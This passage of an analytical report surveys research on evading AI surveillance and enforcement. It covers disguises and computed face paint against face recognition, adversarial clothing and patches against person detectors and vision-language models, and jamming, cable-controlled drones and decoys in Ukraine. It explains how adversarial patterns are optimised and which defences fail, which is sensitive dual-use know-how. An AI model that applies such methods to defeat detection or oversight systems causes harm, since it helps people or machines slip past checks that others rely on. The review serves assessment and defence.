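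That calculation is too simple in at least one way. It predicts a big difference between adding 1,000 faces and adding 3,000, but Petrelli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Either 39 walkers are too few to reveal one, or people differ so much that some disguised faces are misidentified once any sizeable number of strangers is added, while others are still recognized however many are added. Scores for the lit hats and glasses hardly fell, and some even rose. The researchers explain that the system names a video after whoever matches the most frames, so an added stranger can take frames from the wrong person who was previously winning and leave the right person ahead.

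The effect was weaker for the other participants. Only the goggles score fell sharply for the Indian participants, from 67% to 11%. The added collection is mostly photographs of white men, so it probably contained few people who resembled the Indian and Nigerian participants. A national database would contain many people who resemble each citizen.

The fixed configuration with the larger database is the closest in the study to a real deployment. Its clean performance was 95%, and it identified 54% of white participants on average across the ten disguises. But its robust performance is at most 20%, its result against the most effective disguise.

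All 39 walkers were in the database, so the study couldn't measure false alarms about people who aren't on a watchlist, who make up nearly everyone at a march. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Tony Mansfield that did measure them, on London streets in good summer light, with software that British police had bought. The software caught 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist whether the list held 1,000 or 10,000 people, but false alarms rose from one in 60,000 passers-by with the shorter list to one in 6,000 with the longer one.

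Both rates equal one false match per 60 million comparisons. At a fixed threshold, a longer list produces more false alarms but no extra misses, at least for bare faces. But if a ruler loaded 60 million passport photographs, the same threshold would produce about one false match for every person who walked past. The ruler would have to raise the threshold, and people in disguise would be the first to drop below it because their scores are already lower. A large watchlist therefore helps people who cover their faces, though it also puts more of them at risk.

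The software also wrongly names some people more often than others. In 2023, the most common wrong answer was a bearded Indian man in the database. Across all configurations, the software gave his name to bare-faced white walkers 55 times and to disguised ones about 950 times. The volunteers made ten disguised walks for each bare-faced one, so the rate didn't quite double. An AI enforcer of that kind would have repeatedly fined him for what other people did. With the 2024 models, the most common wrong answer was an Indian woman.

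### Painted faces

Artists were designing makeup to defeat face detection well before researchers measured how well it worked. In 2010 Adam Harvey, then a student at New York University, designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and makeup named after the high-contrast paint on First World War ships. He aimed it at the most widely used face detector of the time, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones had published in 2001. Their detector checked a picture for simple contrasts in brightness, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them. CV Dazzle broke up those contrasts, so the detector found no face. Modern neural-network detectors don't depend on a short list of fixed contrasts, so there is little reason to expect the original designs to work on them.

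*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), with funding from the Luxembourg Army, updated the idea by using a computer to design the face paint. The program laid random stripes or chevrons over photographs of faces and measured the cosine similarity between the templates of each face with and without the paint. It then adjusted the colours, angle and width to lower that similarity, and repeated this up to 500 times. The resulting adversarial pattern was meant to work on any face and was simple enough to paint by hand in five to ten minutes. The researchers developed patterns on four face recognition models and tested them on ten, because a protester wouldn't know which model the police used.

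Before painting anyone, the researchers simulated the effect by having GPT-5.2's image generator draw the patterns realistically onto 92 photographs of 32 people. With the best pattern, the ten face-matching models accepted an average of 26% of the pairs of photographs of the same person as a match.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues then painted the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. The average was 99.5% for unpainted faces, 94.9% for a random pattern, 80.2% for the best computed pattern and 82.8% for the best pattern from a restricted range of colours. The table compares the two estimates for the best pattern for each model they tested. Convolutional networks, the older design, build up a picture from small neighbouring patches. Transformers, the newer design, relate all parts of a picture to one another.

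| Model | Design | Simulated accuracy (%) | Accuracy on real faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | Convolutional | 16.2 | 48.7 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | Convolutional | 3.5 | 55.3 |
| SFace | Convolutional, synthetic training faces | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| IDiff-Face | Convolutional, synthetic training faces | 36.5 | 78.7 |
| IResNet50 | Convolutional | 31.0 | 80.1 |
| TransFace | Transformer | 49.7 | 90.7 |
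| SwinFace | Transformer | 48.7 | 94.1 |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 44.2 | 94.4 |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 11.7 | 95.0 |
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 16.8 | 97.2 |

The average of 80.2% describes none of these models well, because the paint nearly halved some models' scores and barely changed others. All three transformers stayed above 90%, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are much more robust, but in their own figures the two most robust models were convolutional. A ruler would choose one of the strong models, whatever its design, and against those the best pattern hid at most about one person in eleven.

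Simulation was badly wrong about the size of the effect. Borsukiewicz and colleagues defend it as a way to rank patterns and models, and it put the three patterns they painted in the right order. It ranked the models much less accurately. IResNet100 was the third most vulnerable of the ten in simulation but the second most robust on real faces.

Part of the gap arises because people apply the paint imperfectly to a face that moves and casts shadows. The setup of the comparison also contributes. The simulated faces came from news photographs, often taken at different times, but each volunteer's real photographs were taken on one day under the same lights, so they were extremely similar even without paint. The paint did lower the similarity scores on real faces, often to just above the threshold, but a score that starts very high can fall a long way without crossing it. A watchlist photograph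 may be years old, which would lower the starting score, and the same paint might then push it below the threshold.

The results also depend on the match threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set theirs on the day, using unpainted photographs of the volunteers, and 20 people are far too few to find a threshold as strict as one false match in 60 million. Several volunteers said their phones wouldn't unlock while they were painted, which the researchers attributed to the phones' stricter threshold. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the watchlist test at the gate. Painted faces would probably evade a police search more often than the 80% figure suggests, but almost certainly less often than the 26% figure suggests.

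Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that covering the face is usually simpler than painting it and hides a person better. Paint matters mainly where a ban or a guard rules out a covering, and it draws the attention of any human watching.

### Ordinary masks

Researchers have tested surgical masks on a much larger scale than any other disguise, because border software still had to recognise the millions of travellers who wore them during the pandemic. NIST runs a continuing evaluation of face recognition algorithms that companies submit. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, ran 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of a million people. They digitally added masks of several shapes and colours to the photographs, then measured how well each algorithm could tell whether a masked and an unmasked photograph showed the same person.

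Even the best algorithms failed on between 5% and 50% of masked faces, according to NIST, and products differed greatly. In slides from later that year, NIST (2020) compared two of the algorithms. Their failure rates without masks were 0.4% and 1%, so a buyer before the pandemic would have had little reason to choose between them. With a wide, light-blue mask of medium height, the rates rose to 2.4% and 43%, respectively.

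*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that companies had submitted after mid-March 2020. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* reported that errors typically fell by about a quarter, though some of the new algorithms still failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces. NIST didn't know which developers had adapted their software for masks, so some of the gain may reflect general progress. Masks that reached higher up the nose caused more errors, which fits what Petrelli and colleagues inferred about the eyes and nose bridge.

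For the November report, NIST also tested pairs of pictures in which both faces were masked. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common than with bare faces, according to NIST's announcement, reprinted in the trade magazine Lab Manager. A ruler who photographed masked people at one march and searched for them at the next would often accuse strangers with similar eyes, because the system could compare only the upper halves of their faces.

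The evaluation continued after 2020, and NIST renamed it in 2023. Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition software, reports in *FRTE Face Masks Effects* that the later edition received 263 submissions and that its own algorithm placed third at matching masked faces with bare ones. A ruler would need the failure rate behind that rank, because the rank shows only how the product compares with its rivals. In August 2025 NIST put its face tests on hold for a system upgrade, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

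Results for bare faces were appearing again by March 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an Iris ID algorithm, ranked slightly above the middle of more than 350, missed 1.08% of matching pairs of border photographs in its best category, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. This is a useful baseline for cooperative people, but the threshold was about 60 times looser than the one the London figures imply.

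The 2020 mask tests differ from a march in similar ways. They compared one photograph with another, and Ngan and colleagues left searches of a whole database for later editions. The masks were drawn onto still photographs of people facing a camera at a border or in a visa office. Nobody was walking, looking at the ground or also wearing sunglasses. The results show that a surgical mask alone no longer guarantees anonymity against good software, but not how many masked people a camera would identify in a crowd. The fall from 62% to 20% at the gate suggests that number would be much lower than NIST's comparisons imply.

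### Software that detects the disguise

A system that can't identify a person may still be able to tell that they are hiding their identity. NIST (2023) tested presentation attack detection, software that judges from an ordinary picture whether somebody is trying to deceive the camera. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the test covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine kinds of deception, including a realistic mask of another person's face and a photograph held up to the camera.

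The test separated impersonation, in which a person tries to pass for somebody else, from evasion, in which a person tries not to look like themselves. It measured all 82 algorithms on impersonation but only 27 on evasion, according to a company announcement on GuruFocus. Banks and phone makers, the main customers, worry more about impersonation, but evasion is more relevant to a protest. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* judged that businesses could trust the best products to catch most attempts at deception, at least in the laboratory, and reported that combining several products improved the results.

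Mask-detection software was built for situations where the person wants something from the system. If a bank's app detects a possible mask, it refuses the login, and the customer has to uncover their face or give up. A protest marcher wants nothing from the camera, so a refusal has no effect on them, and an alert helps a ruler only if someone or something at the scene can act on it.

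## Measuring clothing designed to defeat person detectors

Masks and makeup don't stop software from detecting a body, and detecting a body is enough for a ruler to clear a square or follow somebody down a street. Since 2019, researchers have been computing patterns for shirts, trousers and hats that stop person detectors from finding the wearer.

A face recogniser depends on a small area that a wearer can cover, but a person detector can find someone from a head, a pair of legs or an outline. The wearer therefore has to disguise nearly all of these at once, from every side. Someone who succeeds can also escape the later steps of the enforcement chain. But many systems also run a face detector on the whole image, so an uncovered face still reaches the recogniser even when the clothing defeats the person detector.

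Clothing also helps a crowd much less than it helps someone crossing a guarded field alone. If 1,000 of 10,000 marchers wear outfits that hide them 86% of the time, the camera's count falls by about 9%, and the ruler can still see the march.

### How a pattern survives folds, distance and angle

Researchers compute an adversarial pattern for clothing by working backwards from the detector's score to find which change of colour at each point would lower it. A pattern computed for one photograph fails once the wearer turns, so they compute it over many simulated views. Let f(p, t) be the score a detector gives a person wearing pattern p under conditions t, which include angle, distance, light and posture. They draw many random values of t and search for the p that minimises the average of f(p, t). In recent work, they also simulate cloth on a moving body, so t includes folds. Other terms in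 the calculation favour colours that a printer can produce and smooth areas that a camera won't blur.

Averaging over a video's frames can overstate how well the clothing protects its wearer. An enforcer may need only a few frames in which the wearer is easy to detect, but many well-hidden frames can outweigh those few in the average.

### From patches to whole outfits

In 2019 Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé published the first printable patch for hiding people from a detector. Others put similar patterns on T-shirts, but a patch works only when it faces the camera, and most tests used only front views of the wearer. Zhanhao Hu and colleagues then covered whole garments, first with a repeating pattern called AdvTexture (2022) and then with AdvCaT (2023), which resembles ordinary camouflage.

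The early designs now work poorly. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2019 patch on a simulated person against YOLOv5, one of a widely used family of fast detectors. The patch hid the person in 12.6% of pictures, while random camouflage that wasn't designed to fool detectors did so in 12.8%. Repeating the patch over all the clothing raised its figure to 62.1%, which means that much of the progress since 2019 has come from covering more of the body. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 41 photographs of people in adversarial T-shirts designed against older detectors. Every model found at least 95% of the people.

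Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, tried to hide a person throughout a walking video. They used a computer to design a shirt, trousers and a hat that would evade an older detector, YOLOv3, giving extra weight to the frames in which the simulated walker was easiest to detect. They made the clothes and filmed 48 clips of about three seconds each, indoors and outdoors. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres up, and the wearer started 3 metres away. They don't report how many people wore the clothes. They counted a frame as a successful evasion if the detector's confidence was below 0.3 or its box barely overlapped the person.

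By that rule the wearer escaped YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames. The clothes also worked against four detectors that the researchers hadn't used to design them, with success rates from 84.1% on YOLOv8 down to 62.8% on Deformable DETR, a transformer. But the wearer escaped for the whole clip in only 19 of 48 clips (39.6%), and in only 6 of 48 when wearing the patterned shirt and trousers without the hat.

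AdvTiles, from August 2026, is a camouflage pattern made of small tiles. Some of its designers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Wang and colleagues tested it in simulation on ten detectors, including Faster R-CNN, two transformers and several YOLO versions, and counted a success when the detector missed the person. Against YOLOv5 it succeeded in 97.5% of pictures. They also made the clothes and filmed them indoors and outdoors, with AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage for comparison. AdvTiles succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main paper doesn't report how many people wore the clothes or break down the filmed results by detector.

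In simulation, the AdvTiles clothing pattern fooled person detectors 95.9% of the time at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. At 9 metres the detectors also missed 32.2% of people in random camouflage, so the pattern accounts for only part of the 60.8%. If a camera were on a pole above a square, most of a crowd there would be more than 9 metres away from it.

The camera's position can change which design hides people better. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, AdvCaT hid people 73.6% of the time and AdvTexture 39.1%. In the one by Zhou and colleagues, AdvTexture hid them 80.7% of the time and AdvCaT 40.8%. Zhou's simulated camera looked down on the wearer at 40 to 70 degrees, whereas Wang's tests of camera height stopped at 30 degrees. The two teams also used different detectors, which may matter as much.

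A pattern also has to work on whatever detector the police use. An AdvTiles pattern computed against YOLOv8 succeeded 97.2% of the time on one other detector and 63.2% on another. *VFACamou* (2026) reports a similar spread for its outfit, from 40% to 96% across eight detectors. One outfit can therefore work on many detectors, but its wearer can't tell beforehand whether it will work on the one overhead.

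### Training a detector to find the wearer

Engineers can harden a detector through adversarial training, which shows it pictures altered to fool it. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) placed computed patches at random spots on the objects in the training pictures, kept the parts of each patch to which the model was most sensitive, and added faint noise over the whole picture. The noise was essential, because a detector trained on patches alone still missed almost everyone wearing a full outfit designed to evade it.

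They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong. An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 86.4 on simulated people without an adversarial outfit, 0.2 on people in AdvTexture and 0.3 on people in AdvCaT. With PBCAT, the scores were 92.5, 60.2 and 56.4, although the researchers had computed the patterns against the hardened detector. The best of twelve other defences scored 30.5 on AdvTexture and 39.6 on AdvCaT. PBCAT's gains were less consistent on other detector designs. A transformer trained with it scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

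The evidence from real footage is much thinner. Li and colleagues ran the ordinary and hardened versions of Faster R-CNN on four videos from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT projects. The ordinary version often missed the wearers, while the hardened one found them in most frames, but the paper gives no percentage. The clothes apparently predate PBCAT, so the footage doesn't show how PBCAT would perform against an opponent who had prepared for it.

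*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the opposite, that one outfit defeats the defences, but PBCAT wasn't among the nine defences tested. Two actors turned in circles in front of a camera. A frame counted as a success for the wearer unless the detector drew a box with a confidence above 0.5 whose overlap with the person's outline was more than half of the area the two covered together. Under this rule, a box around only the head and shoulders counts as a miss, though it would still lead a machine to the right place.

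The two "escaped" columns give the share of frames in that filmed test in which the wearer escaped Faster R-CNN. "Ordinary outfit" means clothes computed against the undefended detector. "Single set" means one outfit computed against the undefended, noise-trained and FNC versions at once. The last column gives the average precision that Li and colleagues measured for the same defence against simulated AdvTexture, with higher figures better for the enforcer.

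| Defence | What it does | Escaped, ordinary outfit (%) | Escaped, single set (%) | Score against AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96 | 96 | 0.2 |
| Noise training | Trains on faint noise over the whole picture | 5 | 65 | 30.5 |
| FNC | Caps unusually strong signals inside the model | 95 | 98 | 6.0 |
| LGS | Dampens areas where colours change abruptly | 28 | 83 | 3.9 |
| IDBD | Masks areas with unusually dense detail | 25 | 70 | Not tested |
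| SAC | Finds patches and removes them | 96 | 96 | 0.3 |
| APE | Finds suspicious areas and caps their signals | 92 | 95 | 0.8 |
| UDF | Surrounds the picture with a computed frame | 73 | 81 | 2.2 |
| Jedi | Finds dense detail and paints over it | 79 | 88 | 2.3 |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a second detector | 96 | 96 | 2.2 |
| PBCAT | Trains on patches and faint noise together | Not tested | Not tested | 60.2 |

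Eight of the nine defences appear in both papers, and in both, all eight do badly against clothes computed to defeat them. Noise training did best in both. With it, the ordinary outfit escaped in 5% of frames, but clothes computed against the noise-trained detector alone escaped in 77%. SAC and NAPGuard gave the same figures as no defence, probably because they look for a patch to remove, and here the pattern covers the whole outfit.

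Neither paper reports a filmed test of real clothes optimized against PBCAT, so nobody yet knows how often PBCAT would detect an informed opponent in the street. The filmed test by Zhang and colleagues is also small. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames of two people. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored both papers, as well as AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so the evidence for attack and defence comes largely from one laboratory.

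### Garments on sale

Protesters are more likely to buy an anti-surveillance shirt than to generate the pattern for one themselves. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a former Guardian technology reporter walked past a popular home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a human, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo got her past the camera undetected. None of the garments fooled a program that looks for the pose of a human body. A pair of glasses meant to block infrared face mapping defeated her phone's face unlock but not the camera.

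The test used one wearer and one camera, and the review doesn't report how many times she walked past in each garment. The results still suggest that a shirt that defeats a cheap consumer detector may have no effect on software that detects people in another way.

In 2023 the Italian label Cap_able claimed that its knitwear hid wearers from facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a company that sells face recognition software, ran its own program on Cap_able's demonstration videos and found every face. NtechLab had an interest in that result, but it isn't surprising, because Cap_able had tested its designs on YOLO, which detects whole people and objects, and the knitwear left the face bare. Both companies could have been right about what they tested, but a customer who believed the advertising could still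 have been identified.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (August 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier worries that these products are mostly "security theater". He argues that nobody has reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes. The adversarial T-shirts that no longer fool any of eleven models support his point about software changes, as does the jump in recognition of people in patterned snoods after a year of new face models. His warning matters most for the lone dissident, who may not learn that a shirt has stopped working until the police arrive.

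### Heat, video and newer models

Thermal cameras record body heat, and a printed pattern hardly shows in their images. Adding a thermal camera to a visible-light one therefore defeats most of the clothes described so far. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an outfit designed to defeat both kinds of camera. Some parts of it carry a printed pattern, and others change how warm the wearer looks.

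Five volunteers wore the outfit in 116 videos, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at 2 to 15 metres. Three detectors combined the visible and thermal images at different stages, and two YOLOv11 models handled them separately. The outfit succeeded if no box with a confidence of at least 0.6 matched the person. It did so in 61% to 79% of cases depending on the detector, averaging 71%. Ordinary clothes and an outfit with a random pattern each averaged 14%, so the computed pattern produced the effect.

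In simulation, the same design had succeeded 99.6% of the time. Success there depended heavily on knowing the set-up. A pattern computed against any one of the three combined detectors alone hid the wearer from the separate YOLOv11 models at most 1% of the time. One computed against all the types together succeeded at least 76% of the time on four systems not used to compute it. Zhu and colleagues tried eight defences, not including PBCAT, and each left the success rate at 70% or more. A thermal camera thus rules out the simplest clothes and makes the rest harder to design, but it doesn't prevent evasion.

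Video helps the enforcer more than a single picture does, because tracking software joins detections from successive frames into a path and continues the path across short gaps. In the walking videos by Zhou and colleagues, YOLOv3 detected the wearer at least once in 29 of the 48 clips, and in those 29 it did so in about 23% of frames on average. With some 180 frames in a clip, that is about 40 detections per clip from which a tracker could start a path. Many trackers require several detections in a row, though, because a single detection is often a false alarm.

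The misses also cluster. If the wearer had an independent 86.2% chance of escaping detection in each frame, escaping 180 frames in a row would be practically impossible, yet it happened in 19 clips. The wearer seems to stay hidden throughout under some combinations of direction and light but not others. Someone walking for longer would pass through more of these combinations, so the share of complete escapes would probably fall well below 39.6% over a minute.

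Developers are beginning to replace detectors with vision-language models, which answer written requests about pictures and can draw a box around "the person". Liang and colleagues compared five small vision-language models with six detectors. They computed a separate patch for each model and pasted it digitally onto people's chests in 331 photographs. They counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, to exclude failures caused merely by covering part of the body. The patches hid the person from the detectors in 18% to 78% of those photographs, and from the vision-language models in 9% to 58%. The model with the 9% rate found only half of the pedestrians in a separate set of street photographs without patches, so it would be a poor choice for detecting people anyway.

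Detectors and vision-language models often fail differently. A fooled detector usually returns no box. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B always returned a box, and when the patch worked, the box nearly always landed elsewhere or covered too little of the person. Software later in the enforcement chain would receive that box as an ordinary result, and a robot might go to the wrong place or stop a bystander. Liang and colleagues used only single-person photographs and models small enough to run on a device, so their results don't show how a large model would perform on images of crowds.

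### A human who glances at the screen

None of these patterns hides the wearer from a human. AdvCaT and AdvTiles are designed to look like ordinary camouflage, so a guard might not look twice at the clothes, but would still see a person where the software had drawn no box. The guard has to be looking at the raw images, however. A guard who reviews only the software's alerts will never see a wearer the software missed, and a ruler would save the most on guards by having them review only alerts.

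Suppose one guard checks 60 cameras in turn, looking at each for five seconds, so that a round takes five minutes. Someone who stands in view for ten minutes will certainly be in the picture when the guard looks, but someone who crosses it in 30 seconds has only about a 12% chance of being seen. One guard for 60 cameras would therefore notice people occupying a square, but would miss most people who slip past a single camera. A ruler could instead give the job to a large vision-language model that looks at raw frames, but none of these researchers tested whether adversarial clothes would fool one.

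## Measuring jamming, decoys and obstruction of drones and robots

Detecting a marcher despite a patterned coat is only part of enforcement. If the ruler wants the street cleared, a machine has to go there, and people can stop it by jamming its radio link, luring it towards a decoy or blocking its path. Most of the available numbers come from Ukraine, where two armies jam and deceive each other's drones every day, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a city.

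### What a machine needs in order to arrive

*Harnessing Ukraine’s Drone Innovations* (KSE Institute, Kyiv, 2025) lists communications, navigation and autonomy as the three pillars of a drone's effectiveness. A small drone usually receives commands and sends back video by radio, and may work out its position from satellite signals. A jammer transmits strongly on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Spoofing uses false satellite signals to make the receiver compute the wrong position. A ground robot also needs a path it can drive along.

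Onboard autonomy removes some of these needs. Software can follow a chosen target in the camera image and steer towards it without commands. It can also replace satellite positioning by comparing successive pictures of the ground to estimate how far the drone has moved. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Skydio, an American drone maker. Skydio's older model kept to fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it in 2022. Its replacement resists jamming and navigates by camera. Camera navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the ground offers fewer usable features from higher up, but it later worked at up to 300 metres. Skydio designed the new drone mainly for commercial and public-safety customers, so the kind of drone that police buy already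 reflects lessons from the war.

| What the machine needs | How people interfere | What onboard autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Jamming | Unnecessary for steering, still necessary if a human must approve each action |
| Satellite positioning | Jamming, spoofing | Cameras can replace it where the ground has enough visible detail |
| Cameras | Glare, covers, misleading images | The machine depends on them more than before |
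| Power | Delay until the battery runs low | Nothing |
| A clear path | Obstacles, crowds, stairs | The machine can steer round some obstacles but can't leave if people surround it |

Autonomy thus replaces dependence on radio, which protesters can rarely attack, with dependence on the camera, which they can.

### How often jamming stops a drone

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the author's count of his own team's flights. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, volunteered for six months on a Ukrainian team flying small explosive drones, which an operator steers through video goggles. The last row of the table is 100 minus the sum of his figures.

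| Outcome | Share of flights (%) |
|---|---|
| Hit the right target and exploded | 43 |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31 |
| Hit the target but didn't explode | About 10 |
| Lost to the Ukrainian side's own jamming | About 3 |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3 |
| Other failures, such as crashes and dead batteries | About 10 |

If the flights lost to enemy jamming had hit as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been 43 out of 69, or 62%. Without any of the three kinds of radio failure, it would have been about 68%. Police drones don't carry a warhead that can fail, so the share that reached the target is a better guide for them. That share was 53% with the radio failures and would have been about 84% without them.

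The 43% leaves out missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or known jamming. With those included, Jajcay puts the success rate at 20% to 30%, so the team turned down between 30% and 53% of requests. A ruler who looked only at the hit rate would miss the requests for which no drone took off. Jajcay also reports that another weapon had already hit most of his team's targets, and a damaged vehicle is easier to hit than a moving one.

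He doesn't say how many flights he counted, and he was arguing that NATO armies shouldn't buy such drones. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) repeat his 43% and 31% in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike*, a paper that the US European Command funded for RUSI, a defence institute in London. Their paper doesn't independently confirm his figures.

Hit rates also change as the opponent learns. According to RUSI figures in Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), the guided rockets that Ukraine fires from American launchers hit 70% of the time in 2022, 30% in 2023 and 2024, and about 8% in 2025. These rockets steer by satellite and by sensors that track their own motion. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives electronic warfare a significant role but also cites the difficulty of finding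 a target's exact coordinates, so jamming doesn't explain the whole decline. A ruler who bought enough rockets for the 2022 hit rate would have needed nearly nine times as many three years later.

### What automatic guidance restores

Russian troops often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Automatic guidance can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away, so the drone no longer needs its operator by the time it enters the jammed area. According to CSIS, this raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80% and cuts the number of drones a unit needs per target from eight or nine to one or two.

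Eight or nine attempts per hit is a success rate of about 12%, which fits the percentages. CSIS also says that guidance makes a strike "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits a rise from 20% but not from 10%. Jajcay's team might have achieved 68% without radio failures, which is close to the lower end of the improved range and gives it mild support from a different source.

The study is based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and gives no count of flights. It is unclear whether the 70–80% is measured from take-off or from the moment the software locks on, and a drone within a kilometre of its target has already survived most of its journey. Many of the people who supplied the figures sell or buy the drones. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that the study's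 researcher, Kateryna Bondar, once advised the Ukrainian government.

Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have it. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, more cautiously described limited machine-learning functions for specific tasks as a step towards fully AI-powered drones. By July 2026, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that Ukraine was using drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in semi-autonomously on Russian supply convoys.

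In the guidance that CSIS describes, the operator confirms the target before the software takes over. The 70–80% figure therefore measures steering and is little evidence of whether software could choose the right target. A tank approved from a kilometre away will still be a tank when the drone arrives, but a protester may have left or may be standing behind a child. Jamming gives a ruler a practical reason to stop requiring human approval, because a machine that needs approval has to wait while the link is down, and one that doesn't can act on an old decision.

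### Control by cable

Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable also saves the battery power that a transmitter would use, and a drone can land beside a road and wait for hours. But the cable can snag on obstacles, and the drone can't circle or double back without tangling it. Other drones can cut the cable by crossing it, so most systems now carry a backup radio, according to Euromaidan Press' *China’s fiber optics just made Ukraine’s drone advantage disappear* (2025).

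Few hit rates for these drones have been published, but satellite data on fires provides an indirect check. Arms Control Wonk's *On ‘FIRMS’ Ground* found that the median distance of strikes rose from 12.3 kilometres in 2024 to 19 kilometres in 2025, which fits reports about the effects of fibre-optic drones but doesn't prove them. Neither army produced the data, so it avoids the bias of units counting their own successes.

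Poor quality and high cost limit how far a ruler could rely on fibre-optic cable. A Ukrainian crew commander says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that few fibre-optic drones on the market are truly reliable. A 50-kilometre spool that once cost about $300 now costs about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost $350. A police drone could use a much shorter cable, but cable suits flight in one direction, which isn't what most policing needs. A drone that follows a crowd through streets has to turn, circle and pass between lamp posts.

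### Counting decoys

Russia's long-range attacks on Ukrainian cities include large numbers of cheap drones that carry little or no explosive and are meant to draw fire. Like the ruler, the defender has more targets than it can check and a limited number of ways to respond.

Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 drones launched that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40% were decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, used Ukrainian Air Force reports to put the decoy share at 38% of the same total. It put the share at about 40% for October 2025 and about 37% for February 2026. An earlier report from the Institute for Science and International Security, *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, estimated that about two thirds of launches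 were decoys but called the number extremely uncertain.

Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that a decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, a strike drone costs $50,000 to $70,000, and Ukrainian air defences can't tell them apart. At the midpoints of those price ranges, December's 2,066 decoys cost as much as 86 strike drones.

None of these counts separates the decoys that Ukraine shot down from the strike drones. The foundation gives an interception rate of 81% for all drones in December. If the defenders can't distinguish the two, they stopped nearly 1,700 decoys, and the effort spent on those protected nothing. But if decoys are easier to hit and the defenders stopped all of them, the rate for strike drones was only 68%. An enforcer that counts every object it catches would overstate its success in the same way whenever people put out decoys.

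Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, reports that the interception rate had risen to 90.1% by June 2026, based largely on the Air Force's own reports. The Monitor exists to recommend support for Ukraine, and the Air Force has reason to report success. In the biggest attacks on Kyiv, the defenders stopped 93–96% of drones, a larger share than in smaller attacks spread over several regions. Spreading drones out apparently helped the attacker more than sending more of them, at least where the defence was dense.

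Ukraine intercepted 44% of ballistic missiles on 15 June, 17% on 2 July and none on 6 July, and Welsch thinks that interceptor missiles were running short. A ruler who relies on AI enforcement could similarly run short of drones or people to check alerts. Suppose 20 drones can each check 12 alerts an hour, and a crowd produces 100 real violations and 500 convincing false ones. The drones can check 240 of the 600 alerts in the first hour, so they reach about 40 of the real violations even if every drone works perfectly. People could also add to the queue by making false reports by phone or online, without building physical decoys.

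CSIS says that AI can identify decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also that camouflage confuses both software and operators, and that engineers have to keep retraining their models. It gives no error rates.

### What carries over to a city

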